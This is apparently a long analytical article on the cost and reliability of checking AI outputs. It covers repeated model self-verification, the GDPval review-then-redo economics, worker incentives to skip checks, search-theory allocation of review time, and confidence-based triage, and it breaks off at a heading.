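The ceiling in these calculations depends on the checker, so a better checking method should raise it. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) tested how far extra computing could raise it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered each question 200 times and then checked each answer up to 50 times, each time rewriting it as a formal argument and looking for errors. The method selected the answer that passed the largest share of its checks. If the top answers had close scores, the model compared them in pairs. The table gives the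 number of questions answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Questions | One answer | Most common of 200 | Best-checked of 200 | At least one of 200 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 15 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| MATH | 500 | 426 | 460 | 467 | 495 |
| LiveBench Math | 200 | 104 | 118 | 135 | 164 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 140 | 63 | 75 | 97 | 137 |

On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 answers gave the same wrong number, and only one was right. The right answer passed 98% of its checks, compared with 76% for the best-scoring wrong answer and 36% for the most common wrong answer. If the model had checked each answer only once, up to about 75 wrong answers would have passed along with the right one, but fifty checks each were enough to tell them apart.

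Repeating the check worked because the model's verdict on the same answer varied between checks, and averaging removed that variation. It would not have helped if a wrong answer had passed 99% of its checks. Nine verdicts from Iyengar's mathematics judges were no better than one because the judges approved many wrong answers almost unanimously.

The model also checked AIME answers more accurately when told to rewrite the answer first. It approved 7% of wrong answers instead of 12%, and 93% of correct ones instead of 89%. For a model that is right 10% of the time, this would raise the accuracy of an approved output from 45% to 60%. The test covered only six questions, and on easier problems rewriting made little difference. Comparing the leading answers in pairs helped more on MATH, where it raised the number of correct choices from 457 to 467. Without these comparisons, 50 checks per answer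 did slightly worse than taking the most common answer.

Zhao and colleagues also found that larger pools made the checks more accurate. On questions where at least one answer was right, the model chose correctly more often as the number of samples grew. They suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a right answer with a clear argument, which is easier to verify. A larger pool also contains more persuasive wrong answers, but the first effect was stronger on these benchmarks.

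Zhao and colleagues estimated that the full procedure cost about $650 per AIME question at the prices of the time. It got four more questions right than taking the most common answer did, or roughly $2,400 for each additional right answer. With a smaller model doing the checking, for about $12 per question, the procedure got seven AIME questions right instead of eight, but its total on LiveBench Reasoning fell from 97 to 84.

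Sampling alone can't get past the limits of a given checker, as Stroebl and colleagues argue, but more work on checking can raise those limits, as Zhao and colleagues argue. The extra work is worthwhile when it exposes wrong outputs that used to pass, which depends on the checker and the task. For a first indication, an overseer can use a small test proposed by Han and run the checker twice on outputs from the same model that are known to be wrong. If the checker's mistakes are independent and it approves 5% of those outputs on the first run, it should approve only about 5% of the approved ones on the second. If it approves most of them again, the money is better spent on a different kind of check.

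Even a check that improves accuracy may use budget that would be better spent on new answers. Iyengar gave each method a fixed budget in which one judge's verdict counted the same as one new answer. Extra verdicts do help on the science questions, but always using nine left too little of the budget for new answers and fell 3.8 percentage points short of the best possible split between answers and verdicts. Always using just one fell 2.6 points short. A planner that first measured the model and the judges on other, labelled questions came within 0.02 points of the best split.

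## Review, then redo: professional tasks in GDPval

In professional work, the person who checks an AI's draft can often do the task themselves. An accountant who rejects a draft memo, for example, can write the memo. This fallback is reliable, but it takes hours, and a proper check can take hours too.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has measured both in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 test tasks across 44 occupations, including lawyer, nurse and film editor. In one task, shown on the researchers' conference poster *GDPval*, a golf club's concierge has to turn notes and screenshots into a manual for handling reservations. Other experts in each occupation then compared unlabelled AI and human versions of the finished work.

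On the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do each one by hand, which cost $361 at typical wages. Reviewing a finished piece of work took 109 minutes and cost $86. From these figures, Patwardhan and colleagues estimated what an expert would save by asking a model for a draft, reviewing it, and doing the job by hand if the draft isn't good enough.

### One try or several

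Let *H* be the time the job takes by hand, *d* the time the model takes to write a draft, *c* the checking cost in minutes, and *w* the probability that the expert accepts a draft. An expert who tries once always spends *d* + *c*. With probability 1 − *w* the draft fails and the expert does the whole job as well, so the expected time is

*d* + *c* + (1 − *w*)*H*.

The expert can also ask for a new draft after each failure. The expert reaches a second draft with probability 1 − *w*, a third with probability (1 − *w*)², and so on. With a limit of *n* drafts, the expected time is

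(*d* + *c*) × (1 − (1 − *w*)^*n*)/*w* + (1 − *w*)^*n* × *H*.

With no limit, this becomes (*d* + *c*)/*w*, because the expert reviews 1/*w* drafts on average.

One try is faster than working by hand if *d* + *c* < *wH*. The condition is the same for any higher limit on tries, and for unlimited tries, where it comes out as (*d* + *c*)/*w* < *H*. Drafts from GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, took about 4.5 minutes, which brings *d* + *c* to 113.5 minutes, compared with 404 minutes by hand. The expert saves time only by accepting more than 113.5/404, or 28%, of the drafts. The break-even acceptance rate for saving money is 24%.

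This is Weitzman's rule for identical candidates. The reservation value of a draft is the value of a finished job minus (*d* + *c*)/*w* minutes of work, and the value of the fallback is the value of a finished job minus *H* minutes of work.

### Why GPT-4o makes the expert slower

Patwardhan and colleagues used each model's win rate against the human experts as its acceptance rate. The speedups below are the time by hand divided by the expected time with AI.

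| Model | Win rate | Drafting time only | One try, then by hand | Unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o, the oldest of the four models, writes a draft in just over a minute, but getting and reviewing the draft takes 110 minutes. It has a one-in-eight chance of sparing the expert 404 minutes of work, which saves about 50 minutes on average, so each try loses about an hour. An expert who kept trying until a draft was usable would review eight drafts on average and spend nearly 15 hours on a job that takes less than seven by hand.

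With GPT-5, the 113.5 minutes give the expert a 39% chance of avoiding the work, which saves an average of 158 minutes before that time is subtracted. The net saving is 44 minutes if the expert tries once and 113 minutes if the expert keeps trying until a draft passes. GPT-5 drafts 90 times faster than the expert works, so drafting time makes almost no difference to either figure. If the drafts were instant, the one-try speedup would rise only from 1.12× to 1.14×.

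### What better drafts can save

If the expert accepted 80% of drafts, a job would take 194 minutes on average with one try (a 2.1× speedup) and 142 minutes with unlimited tries (2.8×). Even if every draft passed, each job would still take the expert 113.5 minutes, so the speedup cannot exceed 3.56×. If drafts were instant, the limit would be 3.7×.

Models had passed the 80% mark by the spring of 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives GDPval scores for several models, counting a tie with the human expert as a success. The table applies the formulas to those scores, assuming that the expert accepts every win and tie, still needs 109 minutes for a review, and redoes failed jobs from scratch.

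Newer models may also spend longer on a draft. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that the model worked more than 11 times as fast as an expert. If an expert still takes 404 minutes on the average job, the model could take up to 37 minutes per draft, so the table gives results for both drafting times.

| Model | Wins or ties | One try, 4.5-minute drafts | Unlimited tries, 4.5-minute drafts | One try, 37-minute drafts | Unlimited tries, 37-minute drafts |
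|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 1.6× | 2.4× | 1.5× | 1.9× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 2.1× | 2.9× | 1.8× | 2.2× |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 2.2× | 3.0× | 1.9× | 2.3× |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 2.3× | 3.0× | 2.0× | 2.4× |

If a draft takes 37 minutes, the ceiling falls to 2.8×. This counts the wait as working time, so an expert who does other work while waiting loses less.

With GPT-5.5 and 4.5-minute drafts, one try takes 174 minutes on average, and the expert now spends most of that time, 109 minutes, on review. Making every draft acceptable would save 61 minutes, while halving the review time would save 54.5.

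The same calculation isn't possible for the models on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which includes releases up to November 2026. The leaderboard ranks models by Elo rating, a relative scale that doesn't show what share of drafts an expert would accept.

### What counts as good enough

A win rate is only a rough guide to how many drafts an expert would accept, partly because the expert may or may not accept ties. GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of comparisons but clearly won only 49.8%. With 37-minute drafts, one try gives a speedup of 1.5× if the expert accepts ties and 1.2× if not.

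A draft can also lose to an expert's version and still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked another group of experts to rate a sample of the GPT-5 drafts that had lost. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". In another 23%, the rater thought the AI's version was better than the human's. The remaining 48% or so called the draft acceptable but weaker than the human's.

If those ratings hold for all the losing drafts, only about 18% of GPT-5's drafts were unfit for use. An expert who wanted work as good as their own would accept 39% of the drafts and finish 1.12 times as fast, while one who wanted only usable work would accept 82% and finish 2.2 times as fast.

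Some jobs call for a much stricter standard. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests AI agents on tax work, including finding problems the client overlooked. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, met at least 95% of the grading criteria in only 10.8% of attempts. If the times were the same as on GDPval, an expert who insisted on that standard and gave the model one try would work at 0.85× their speed without it.

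### Repairing a failed draft

The formulas add a full 404 minutes of expert time for each failure, although many failed drafts need only a corrected table or a missing paragraph. Lijo therefore calculated a range for GPT-5's one-try speedup, from 1.12× if every failure means starting again to 3.56× if failures take no time to fix. The speedup can't exceed 3.56× because the expert still has to review each draft. The true figure depends on how long repairs take, which GDPval did not measure. If the average repair took half as long as the whole job, the speedup would be 1.7×.

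For GPT-5.5, the same method gives a range of 2.3× to 3.56× with 4.5-minute drafts. The range is narrower because fewer drafts need repair.

Lijo also counts the time the worker spends explaining the job to the model, which the GDPval formulas leave out. The test tasks came with detailed instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed context from the prompts, shortening them to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse. If writing down the missing context took an expert 20 minutes, GPT-5's one-try speedup would fall to 1.06× and the ceiling to 3.0×.

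Other simplifications bias the estimate against the AI. A colleague or manager often reviews work done without AI too. If that review also took 109 minutes, whether the expert did the job from the start or redid it after rejecting the AI's output, GPT-5's one-try speedup would rise to 1.2× and the ceiling to 4.5×. An expert who asks for a second draft can also improve the prompt, and will probably review the new draft faster, having already read the reference files.

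### Failures that the reviewer misses

The formulas also assume that the reviewer recognises every bad draft. In GDPval, human graders agreed with each other on only 71% of comparisons, even though they could compare two versions of the work, while a reviewer usually has only one.

A careless review makes the time savings look larger. If the expert misses a fifth of GPT-5's failed drafts, they redo 49% of jobs instead of 61%, and the average cost of a job falls from $307 to $263, compared with $361 by hand. But in 12% of jobs, the expert approves a draft that should have failed. The $98 saving over working by hand disappears if those failures cost more than about $800 each on average.

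Many of those failures would be second-rate work, which may cost little. About 3% of the failures the experts rated were catastrophic, including errors as serious as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. If only these caused losses, each would have to cost about $27,000 to cancel the saving. In medicine or law, some could easily cost that much. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates leave out such losses.

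People let errors through in practice. Lijo reworks an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI averaged 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time, while those with GPT-4 averaged 30.9 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time. Using GPT-4 saved 6.8 minutes per task but added about 14 wrong answers per hundred, so it was worth using only if correcting a wrong answer took less than 49 minutes.

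### Easy and hard tasks

The 220 tasks took experts between half an hour and 100 hours, and the models won most often on tasks of less than two hours. Failures are therefore more common on the jobs that take longest to redo. The published speedups don't reflect this, because they are calculated as if all the tasks were equally long and equally likely to succeed.

Suppose half the tasks take 100 minutes by hand and the expert accepts 50% of the drafts, while the other half take 708 minutes and the expert accepts 28%. The averages are still 404 minutes and 39%, but the expert now spends 280 minutes per task redoing rejected drafts instead of 246, and the one-try speedup for GPT-5 falls from 1.12× to 1.03×.

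Repeated tries lose more of their speedup when some tasks are harder for the model than others. Suppose instead that all tasks take equally long, but the model succeeds on 68% of attempts at half of them and 10% at the other half. After one failure, the task is probably a hard one, and the next draft has only a 25% chance of passing. The break-even point is 28%, so the expert should then do the job by hand. This reduces the best available speedup from 1.39× to 1.12×. An expert who kept asking for drafts until one passed would take 651 minutes on average, much longer than working by hand.

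### When someone else bears the loss

So far the expert has reviewed every draft because the formulas require it. A real worker may find it easier to send the draft on unread. By the break-even rule, with perfect reviews and full redos, a review saves the worker time only if an escaped failure would cost that worker more than

*H* + *c*/(1 − *w*).

A worker has a selfish reason to review a GPT-5 draft only if they personally stand to lose at least 583 minutes, or about 10 hours, however much the employer or the client would lose. This threshold rises as the model improves, because the review finds fewer failures. With GPT-5.5 it is 1,126 minutes, or about 19 hours.

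*Delegation and Verification Under AI* builds this conflict into its model of when workers delegate and when they check. In the default example, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 from a right output and loses 6 from a wrong one, a difference of 14. The employer gains 14 from a right output and loses 12 from a wrong one, a difference of 26. The employer also bears a cost equal to 30% of the worker's effort, for instance through pay.

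Using the AI's output unchecked lowers the chance of a right result by 10 percentage points. The worker loses 1.4 from this, so a worker who can't check well will delegate whenever doing the job by hand takes more than 1.4 in effort. The employer loses 2.6 and gains only 30% of the effort the worker saves, or about 0.4 when that effort is 1.4.

Checking takes effort too, at a cost of up to 1 for the most thorough check. The worker chooses how much effort to spend, and each additional unit of effort catches fewer errors than the last. When the worker finds an error, they redo the job by hand and are again right 75% of the time. The table shows the best choice for four kinds of worker at the default values.

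| Effort to do the job by hand | Errors the most thorough check would catch | What the worker does | Right outputs | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 23% or 29% | Works by hand | 75% | 3.15 | 7.10 |
| 1.45 | 23% | Delegates, doesn't check | 65% | 3.10 | 4.90 |
| 1.35 | 31% | Delegates, checks lightly | 69% | 3.18 | 5.83 |
| 1.35 | 62% | Delegates, checks carefully | 80% | 4.10 | 8.39 |

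The workers in the first two rows are almost identical. The second finds the job slightly harder to do by hand and would get a payoff of 3.05 that way, so delegating gains that worker just 0.05, while the employer loses 2.2.

A little more skill at checking can also hurt the employer. A worker whose most thorough check would catch 29% of errors still does the job by hand. At 31%, the worker slightly prefers to delegate to the AI and check lightly. That light check catches only 16% of the AI's errors, so fewer outputs are right than when the worker did the job by hand. The employer benefits only if the worker is much better at checking, as in the last row.

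These switches are sudden because the worker delegates either the whole job or none of it. In a version of the model where handing over more of the job becomes steadily more burdensome, some workers delegate only part of it and the change is more gradual, but the conflict of interest remains.

In the model, a better AI can also lead to worse work. Suppose the AI's accuracy rises from 65% to 70%. The worker in the first row who is worse at checking now prefers to delegate without checking. The share of right outputs falls from 75% to 70%, and the employer's payoff falls from 7.10 to 6.20. Workers who overestimate the AI delegate too much for the same reason, even when it hasn't improved.

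There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. To show how an employer could fit the model to its own records, the researchers used data on one clinician reading chest X-rays. With the AI's output, the clinician spent about a third less time per case and got 39.5% of cases completely right instead of 44.7%. This is consistent with the risk the model describes, but the difference in accuracy is only two of the 38 X-rays.

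### Paying for right answers or for checking

An employer can try to restore the worker's interest in getting the job right by paying a bonus of 1 for each correct output. The worker in the second row then goes back to working by hand, and the employer's payoff, net of the bonus, rises from 4.90 to 6.3. But the employer also pays the bonus to workers who were already working by hand, and loses 0.75 on each of their jobs.

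If the employer can see how carefully a worker checks, it can pay for that effort directly. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* tests a reward of 0.2 per unit of checking effort, paid only to workers who delegate. With this reward, the worker in the second row starts to check a little, and the employer's payoff rises from 4.90 to 5.30. But the same reward leads another worker, the one in the first row whose most thorough check would catch 29% of errors, to delegate instead of working by hand. That worker checks with moderate care and catches 21% of the AI's errors, and the employer's payoff falls from 7.10 to 5.97.

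## Sharing limited checking time over many drafts

The GDPval estimates used the same 109-minute review time for every draft. In practice a reviewer can stop sooner or read for longer, and usually finds more in the first few minutes than in the last few. The overseer therefore has to choose how long each check should last, and when several drafts are waiting, spending more time on one leaves less for the others.

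### How long to check one draft

Lijo treats the reviewer of a single draft as someone looking for a lost object. The draft contains at most one error that matters. If the error is there, the time it takes to find follows an exponential distribution with a mean of *k* minutes, so a check of *t* minutes has a detection rate of

*s* = 1 − *e*^(−*t*/*k*).

With a *k* of 5, a five-minute check finds 63% of errors and a ten-minute check finds 86%. Each additional five minutes finds 63% of the remaining errors.

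The break-even rule can now decide about each minute instead of the whole check. After *t* minutes, the probability that the draft contains an error the reviewer hasn't found is *qe*^(−*t*/*k*). Another minute finds it with a probability of about 1/*k*, which saves *L* − *R*. If all the costs are in minutes, the extra minute is worth spending as long as

*qe*^(−*t*/*k*) × (*L* − *R*)/*k* > 1.

The best checking time is the point where the two sides are equal:

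*t* = *k* ln(*q*/*q\**), where *q\** = *k*/(*L* − *R*).

If the error rate is below *q\**, even the first minute costs more than it saves, and the overseer should use the draft unchecked.

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair and 600 minutes to deal with if it escapes, so *q\** is 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%. A draft with an error rate of 10% calls for 5 × ln(11.8), or about 12 minutes, of checking.

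### Why a better model may not reduce escaped errors

The table applies the formula to other error rates. The last two columns give the expected time per draft in minutes, including repairs and escaped errors.

| Error rate | Best checking time (minutes) | Escaped errors | Cost with the best check | Cost with no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 | 0.85% | 25.8 | 180 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 0.85% | 18.3 | 60 |
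| 3% | 6.3 | 0.85% | 11.6 | 18 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.85% | 5.9 | 6 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% | 3.0 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The model is 30 times as reliable in the fourth row as in the first, but just as many errors escape. The reviewer always stops when the chance of an unfound error has fallen to *q\**, because another minute of checking is no longer worthwhile. A worse draft takes longer to reach that point but ends up just as reliable. A better model reduces the number of escaped errors only when its error rate is below *q\**.

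As long as checking is still worthwhile, each tenfold fall in the error rate saves *k* ln 10, or 11.5 minutes, of checking per draft. If the stakes are high enough to put *q\** below 0.1%, moving from 90% to 99% accuracy saves as much checking time as moving from 99% to 99.9%, though the first step adds ten times as many percentage points to a leaderboard score.

Faster checking does reduce escaped errors. Suppose the model supplies a source for every figure, and this halves *k* to 2.5 minutes. Then *q\** and the share of drafts with an escaped error both fall to 0.42%. The best checking time for a draft with a 10% error rate falls from 12.3 minutes to 7.9. At a 1% error rate it rises from 0.8 minutes to 2.1, because faster checking makes the extra minutes worthwhile.

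The prediction of a constant escape rate assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate and counts the whole loss. Lijo hasn't tested this prediction on people.

### The cost of trusting the model too much

Suppose a reviewer believes that the error rate is 1% when it is really 10%. The reviewer checks each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and 8.5% of drafts go out with an error instead of 0.85%. This saves the reviewer about 12 minutes per draft, but there is a net loss of 33.5 minutes per draft after counting the errors that get through.

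In general, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate by a factor of *m* loses

*k*(*m* − 1 − ln *m*)

minutes per draft, provided the reviewer still checks a little. For a factor of ten this comes to 6.7*k*. Overestimating the error rate by the same factor loses only 1.4*k*, or 7 minutes in the example. The reviewer spends 11.5 minutes too long on each draft but recovers 4.5 of them because fewer errors escape.

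The asymmetry matters to an overseer who doesn't know the error rate. Suppose 1% and 10% seem equally likely. The expected loss is proportional to the error rate, so the overseer should check as if the rate were the average of the two, 5.5%, which means checking for 9.4 minutes. That is longer than 6.6 minutes, the average of the best checking times for 1% and 10% (0.8 and 12.3 minutes).

Trusting the model too much is hard to notice because it makes the work look efficient. Lijo proves that, for any detection curve, such overtrust never lengthens the work and never reduces the number of errors that escape checking. When he misled an AI reviewer about the error rate, it behaved as predicted.

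### How many clean audits before checking can stop

The overseer should stop checking only when the error rate is below *q\**, and can find that out only by checking. If the true rate were exactly 0.85%, there would be a 5% chance of finding no errors in 352 drafts. An overseer who wants 95% confidence that the rate is lower than that therefore needs 352 clean audits in a row. In other cases, the number needed is approximately 3/*q\**. If an escaped error meant losing 6,000 minutes instead of 600, the overseer would need about 3,600 clean audits.

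The count of 352 audits assumes that an audit never misses an error. A 12-minute check misses about 8% of errors, which raises the number of audits to 385 and the work to about 79 hours. If an audit finds one error, the number rises to roughly 560, even if no audit misses an error. A model with a true error rate of half *q\**, low enough to justify leaving its output unchecked, has only a 22% chance of getting through 352 audits without an error.

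An overseer might reasonably settle for fewer clean audits. If the error rate is twice *q\**, skipping checks loses only 1.5 minutes per draft, but at ten times *q\** it loses 33.5. After 34 clean audits, the overseer can rule out the higher rate with the same 95% confidence. Auditing a few further drafts at random would then gradually narrow the remaining range of possible error rates.

Either way, the result applies only to the kind of task the overseer audited. A high score on a public benchmark is no substitute for an audit, because it doesn't measure how often the model errs on the overseer's own work.

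### When errors don't turn up at a steady rate

The exponential curve assumes that a reviewer is equally likely to find a remaining error in any minute of the check, which may not be true in practice. A reviewer may need to understand a contract before noticing what is wrong with it, and so find errors faster as the check goes on. A draft may also mix obvious errors with very obscure ones, so that the reviewer finds many in the first minute and few after that.

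Lijo tried both patterns using Weibull distributions, which allow the rate of finding errors to rise or fall over time. The table applies them to the running example. In every row, five minutes of checking finds 63% of errors.

| How errors turn up | Best time at 10% errors | Escaped | Best time at 30% errors | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily (exponential) | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
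| Slowly at first (Weibull, shape 2) | 9.8 minutes | 0.22% | 11.3 minutes | 0.19% |
| Obvious ones early (Weibull, shape 0.5) | 10.1 minutes | 2.4% | 22.5 minutes | 3.6% |

The escape rate is no longer constant. When checking finds errors slowly at first, slightly more errors escape with a better model, and when it finds the obvious ones early, fewer escape. The slow start also makes very short checks pointless, so the best checking time is zero until the error rate reaches 1.3%, where it jumps to 5.6 minutes. Trusting the model too much still never helped. In 11 of Lijo's 12 comparisons it made the work faster but worse, and in the other it made no difference.

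In the original formula, the reviewer also reads for the full time, even after finding the error. If the reviewer stops once the error is found, the share of drafts with an escaped error falls slightly as drafts get worse, from 0.84% at an error rate of 2% to 0.77% at 10% and 0.60% at 30%. This happens because the reviewer approves a draft once the chance that it still contains an error has fallen to *q\**, and fewer of a worse model's drafts reach that point.

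Longer drafts are a bigger practical problem. If a draft twice as long takes twice as long to search, *k* and *q\** both double, and so does the share of drafts that go out with an error. The effect is stronger if the reviewer does a fixed amount of checking. For example, if a report contains two false claims and the reviewer checks ten claims at random, the chance of finding at least one false claim is 76% when the report contains 20 claims, but only 19% when it contains 100. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) recommends checking more as the number of claims grows, or limiting the length of the output. Its experiments used collections of claims already labelled true or false, and assumed that every check was correct.

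### Dividing a fixed amount of time

Lijo's formula is the simplest case of a problem that Bernard Koopman studied for the US Navy. In *The Optimum Distribution of Effort*, Koopman (1953) asked how to divide limited effort between two related tasks, and Koopman (1957) extended the answer to searching. According to *Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986), the field began during the Second World War, when Koopman and his colleagues worked in an antisubmarine research group. Searchers later used search theory to look for a hydrogen bomb lost off Spain in 1966 and the submarine *Scorpion* in 1968.

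A naval searcher has a fixed number of hours and several regions where the target might be. The probability of finding it in the right region follows the same exponential curve as before. An overseer has a fixed number of minutes and several drafts, each with an expected loss of *A* = *q*(*L* − *R*) that a perfect check would prevent. After *t* minutes of checking, a draft has an expected loss of *Ae*^(−*t*/*k*) left, and the next minute prevents a loss of

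(*A*/*k*) × *e*^(−*t*/*k*).

The best plan makes the gain from another minute of checking equal for every draft that gets any time. If another minute would gain more on one draft than on another, the overseer could do better by moving a minute to it. A draft gets no time if its first minute would gain less than this common level. *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) derives the same threshold for any number of regions.

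Suppose three drafts have expected losses of 100, 40 and 10 minutes, *k* is 10 for each, and the reviewer has 20 minutes in all.

| How the reviewer divides 20 minutes | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 | Expected loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 77.0 |
| Everything on the first draft | 20 | 0 | 0 | 63.5 |
| In proportion to the expected losses | 13.3 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 58.6 |
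| With equal gains from the last minute | 14.6 | 5.4 | 0 | 56.5 |

Under the best plan, the reviewer checks the first two drafts until each has a remaining loss of 23.3, and skips the third because its loss is only 10 to begin with. Dividing the time in proportion to the losses is almost as good. Most of the benefit comes from treating the drafts differently, so rough estimates of the losses may be enough.

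Suppose the reviewer hands out the minutes one at a time. The first 9.2 go to draft 1 and lower its expected loss to 40. After that, drafts 1 and 2 share the time equally. Draft 3 would get time only if the reviewer had more than 36.9 minutes. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) describes the same process at sea. Rescuers search the spot most likely to hold the target until it is no more likely than the water around it, and then they widen the search.

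The guide also explains that a search in stages can do as well as one long search, provided that each stage takes account of the earlier ones. A reviewer with ten minutes in the morning and ten in the afternoon ends up dividing the time among the drafts in the same way as one who has all 20 minutes at once.

A fixed budget changes which drafts are worth checking. At the end of the 20 minutes, another minute of checking would still prevent 2.3 minutes of loss, so the overseer should add checking time if they can do so by giving up less than that. Until they do, a draft is worth checking only if the first minute would prevent at least 2.3 minutes of loss. A fourth draft with an expected loss of 20 minutes would be worth checking for 6.9 minutes on its own, but it should not be checked under this budget because the first minute would prevent only 2 minutes of loss.

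### What the simple division leaves out

The example uses the same *k* for every draft, although some are easier to check than others. If errors in the second draft took two minutes to find on average, that draft would come first, because the first minute spent checking it would prevent a loss of about 20, twice as much as the first minute spent on the first draft. It would also need less time overall. The best split would be 15.5 minutes for the first draft and 4.5 for the second, leaving a loss of 35.4.

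The formula also ignores the time a reviewer needs to become familiar with a new draft. If that took three minutes, the best split between the first two drafts would leave a loss of 72.8, compared with 68.3 if the reviewer spent all 20 minutes on the first. Richardson lists the burden of switching between regions among the problems that search theory couldn't yet solve well, along with false targets, which are the equivalent of false alarms. The exponential curve may be wrong here too. *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (de Guenin, 1961) gives a general condition that the best plan must meet for other detection curves.

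Koopman's searcher is also looking for a single target, so finding it ends the search, whereas each of several drafts may contain an error. A reviewer who finds the error in draft 1 after three minutes can spend the remaining 11.6 minutes on the other drafts, so adjusting the plan during the review can give better results than the table suggests.

A more serious difficulty is that the overseer has to estimate the expected losses. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) points out that the optimal plan maximises the chance of success according to the searcher's own beliefs, but the true chance may be different. The plan for the three drafts is still better than equal shares unless the third draft's true expected loss is more than 52, over five times the estimate. But if the overseer has swapped the estimates for the first and third drafts, the plan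 leaves a loss of 125.6, compared with 77 under equal shares.

Checking outputs can improve estimates of the AI's reliability. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) studies a firm that doesn't know how reliable its AI is on each of many tasks. The firm checks the outputs in batches and learns from each batch where further human checking would help most.

### Triage by stated confidence

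Past checks can give an average error rate for a type of task, but the overseer also needs to know which drafts are more likely to contain errors. The easiest method is to have the model state how confident it is in each answer, so that reviewers can start with the answers it is least confident in.

Ahuja tested this on the six kinds of document work from regulated finance, using four model families and running everything three times. In the first version, the model only did the task. In the second, it also had to cite a passage for each answer, state its confidence and decline to answer if the document gave no support. The third added a pass in which the model re-read and corrected its output.

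Ahuja used half the cases to choose a confidence level below which a person would review the answer, aiming to leave no more than 1% of answers wrong. Ahuja then applied that level to the other half, as a firm might after a pilot.

| Version | Answers needing review | 1% limit held in | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 configurations | 9.7 seconds |
| Citations and confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
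| Citations, confidence and self-check | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

Using stated confidence roughly halved the amount of review and added two seconds of computing, but it broke the 1% limit in three of 20 configurations. These counts don't match Ahuja's statement that only the self-check version failed to hold the limit.

The self-check appears to save a little more work, but some of that saving may come from reviewing too little. The threshold chosen in advance sent 44% of the self-check version's answers to review, while meeting the limit would have required checking 47%, even for a reviewer who knew where the errors were. Without the self-check, reviewers would have checked 49% of answers, though 40% would have been enough with the same hindsight.

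The 100% figure for the plain version exaggerates the benefit of stated confidence, because a reviewer without confidence scores could still skip some answers. The models made no errors when extracting fixed fields, so a firm could learn from the pilot to check those answers less. Even choosing answers at random would save some work. About 5.2% of answers were wrong in the version with citations and confidence, so a reviewer who checked a random 81% of the answers and found every error in them would leave 1% wrong. With that rough average error rate, the confidence scores reduced the share of answers to review from 81% to 49%.

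Reviewers also miss errors. If they caught only 80% of the errors in the answers they checked, a batch that should have 1% of its answers wrong after review would end up with about 1.8% wrong.

### How weak the signal was

Ahuja measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones using the *AUC*, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false alarms at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The average AUC was 0.63 with stated confidence and 0.65 with the self-check.

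On summaries of real public filings, where an error meant that a passage the model cited wasn't in the filing, it was 0.52. This doesn't prove that confidence is equally useless for spotting false claims, because a model's confidence in a claim may have little to do with whether it quoted the source exactly. Software can check quotations cheaply, and a firm that relied on the confidence scores would have learned almost nothing about which quotations to check.

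The study is small, with six tasks, four models and three repeats, and the 1% limit comes from one practitioner's judgement. Four of the six tasks used tidy synthetic documents, which have the advantage of an exact answer key. But Ahuja found one case where the key was wrong, so two models lost marks for correct answers and a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake.

Confidence can be a much better guide on short factual questions. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.96 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions. The models made only nine and eight errors, respectively, so the exact figures are uncertain. Rewording the confidence question for the same answers moved 4 to 9% of the scores across an 80% threshold, so a firm that rewrites its prompt may need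 a new threshold.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) offers one explanation for the weaker results. Stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether a model would later commit to its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right.

Asking a model to re-check its own answers has a similar weakness. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model approved 98% of its correct answers on re-checking, but also 68% of its wrong ones. If 5% of answers are wrong, a model with those approval rates would flag 3.5% of all answers, and nearly half of the flagged answers would be wrong. The flagged answers are worth checking, but about two-thirds of the errors would be in answers the model didn't flag.

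### Confident errors

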